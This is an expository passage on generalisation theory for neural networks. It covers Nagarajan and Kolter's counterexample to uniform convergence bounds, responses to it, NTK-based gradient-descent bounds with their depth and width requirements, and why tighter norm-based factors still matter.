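Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a learning problem in which no two-sided uniform convergence bound can be useful, whichever norms it uses. A two-sided bound limits the difference between training and test error in both directions.

The classifier is linear, and each input has two parts.

- The signal is 2u for one class and −2u for the other, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n.
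- The noise consists of D independent normal coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. Afterwards, the weights on the signal are 2nu. The weights on the noise are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

The classifier's output multiplied by the correct label is positive when the prediction is correct. On a new example, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to this product, and the noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation about 32√(n/D). If D = 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.

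The weights include each training example's noise vector, so on that example the noise adds its squared length, about 32, and raises the score to about 36. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes about −32. The score falls to about −28, and the classifier misclassifies every altered example.

The altered training set is as likely as the original because normal noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share of possible training sets, but these must be the same sets for all classifiers. If they make up a quarter of all possibilities, they and their altered versions together make up at most half. So there are training sets for which the bound must hold both on the set itself and on its altered version. The classifier trained on such a set can have a test error near 0 and an error of 1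 on the altered version, so the bound must be close to 1.

This argument uses only classifiers that training produces, all of which have low test error. Choosing a smaller class or proving a sharper bound for it therefore cannot help. The standard norm-based bound also fails here. The weights have length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. The √n cancels, so the main term is 6 × 5.7/36, or about 0.94, for every n. The classifier has only one layer, so the depth factor does not cause this failure.

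Nagarajan and Kolter demonstrated the same effect experimentally in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons. They trained it to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the new points. They conjecture that training often produces a decision boundary that is simple overall but has small distortions around the training points.

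### Limits of the counterexample

In the linear construction, the signal weakens and the noise gains dimensions as n grows, so the task itself changes with the sample size.

The classifier's error on the altered data is far above its test error, but a guarantee only needs to rule out a training error far below the test error, so a one-sided bound might still work. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but point out that existing techniques give two-sided bounds. They show that their result also covers PAC-Bayes bounds, although these are usually stated as one-sided.

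*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) compares the trained classifier with a related surrogate from a class where uniform convergence works, and applies this method to an example inspired by Nagarajan and Kolter's. Uniform convergence can therefore help explain generalisation even when it fails for the trained classifier directly.

Nagarajan notes that the result also does not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. He considers that case less relevant to the puzzle because networks often generalise well without such regularisation.

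### Bounds for gradient descent

An alternative is to analyse the training algorithm together with the network. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for deep ReLU networks with two classes, inputs of norm 1 and fixed output weights.

Their main assumption comes from neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory. Close to its random starting point, a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, with the derivatives of the output as its features. Li and colleagues assume that a linear classifier with weights of length 1 can separate the training data using these features, with a margin of at least γ. This γ is not the output margin in the 2017 bound. They then prove that the expected loss, averaged over the steps of gradient descent, is at most of order

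L^6/(nγ²),

up to logarithms. Halving this bound takes about twice as many examples, compared with four times as many for a bound that decreases as 1/√n.

The proof first shows that gradient descent stays close to a reference network near the starting point. It then applies uniform convergence to this small neighbourhood, whose Rademacher complexity has no explicit depth factor. Because the training loss becomes very small, the error depends mainly on the square of the complexity, which gives the faster rate.

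Depth affects the bound through the largest possible loss in the neighbourhood. Earlier proofs tracked a change in the weights through the network one layer at a time and gained a constant factor at each layer, so their bounds grew exponentially with L. Li and colleagues first control the hidden layers on a finite set of inputs, then extend the result to all inputs. The size of this set is exponential in L, but the required width depends only on the logarithm of that size. A change of size R in the weights then alters the output by at most about L²R, up to logarithmic factors. This contributes L⁴ to the final rate, and the choice of reference network contributes another L².

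With the random starting weights used in this analysis, the spectral norms of ten hidden layers multiply to about 16,000. The gradient-descent bound avoids that product, but its explicit depth factor, L^6, is a million for ten layers. The word "optimal" in the title refers to n and γ. Li and colleagues do not prove that L^6 is necessary. Their experiments use only two-layer networks, so they do not test the dependence on depth.

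The theorem also requires extremely wide networks. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width must be at least of order n³L^16 d/γ^8, where d is the number of input coordinates. For ten layers, 1,000 examples, 100 coordinates and γ = 1, that is about 10^27 neurons per layer. Ledent and colleagues criticise NTK-based bounds for such requirements and cite evidence that networks in this regime do not outperform moderately wide ones.

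### What tighter factors would still show

The factors are still worth studying because they help determine which limits on the weights are enough to guarantee learning. If training finds a network with small norms and large margins, a uniform convergence bound gives a number of examples that guarantees low test error for every data distribution, regardless of how training found the network.

Uniform convergence may fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution, even though it is necessary for a class to be learnable in the usual sense. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes this distinction in discussing Nagarajan and Kolter's result.

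The factors can greatly change how many examples are needed to guarantee learning. With one hidden layer, that number grows with the width if only the spectral norms are limited, but not if the Frobenius norm is limited. The sample size implied by the 2017 bound includes a factor of L³, which is 1,000 for a ten-layer network. If that factor is only an artefact of the proof, limits on the norms guarantee learning from far fewer examples than the theorem suggests.

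The answer also matters for designing regularisers, because training can limit norms directly. Such limits slightly reduced test error in the residual-network experiments on CIFAR-10. In the AlexNet experiments, however, weight decay did not visibly produce the larger normalised margins that the theory would favour, and Bartlett and colleagues left open how to design a regulariser that would.
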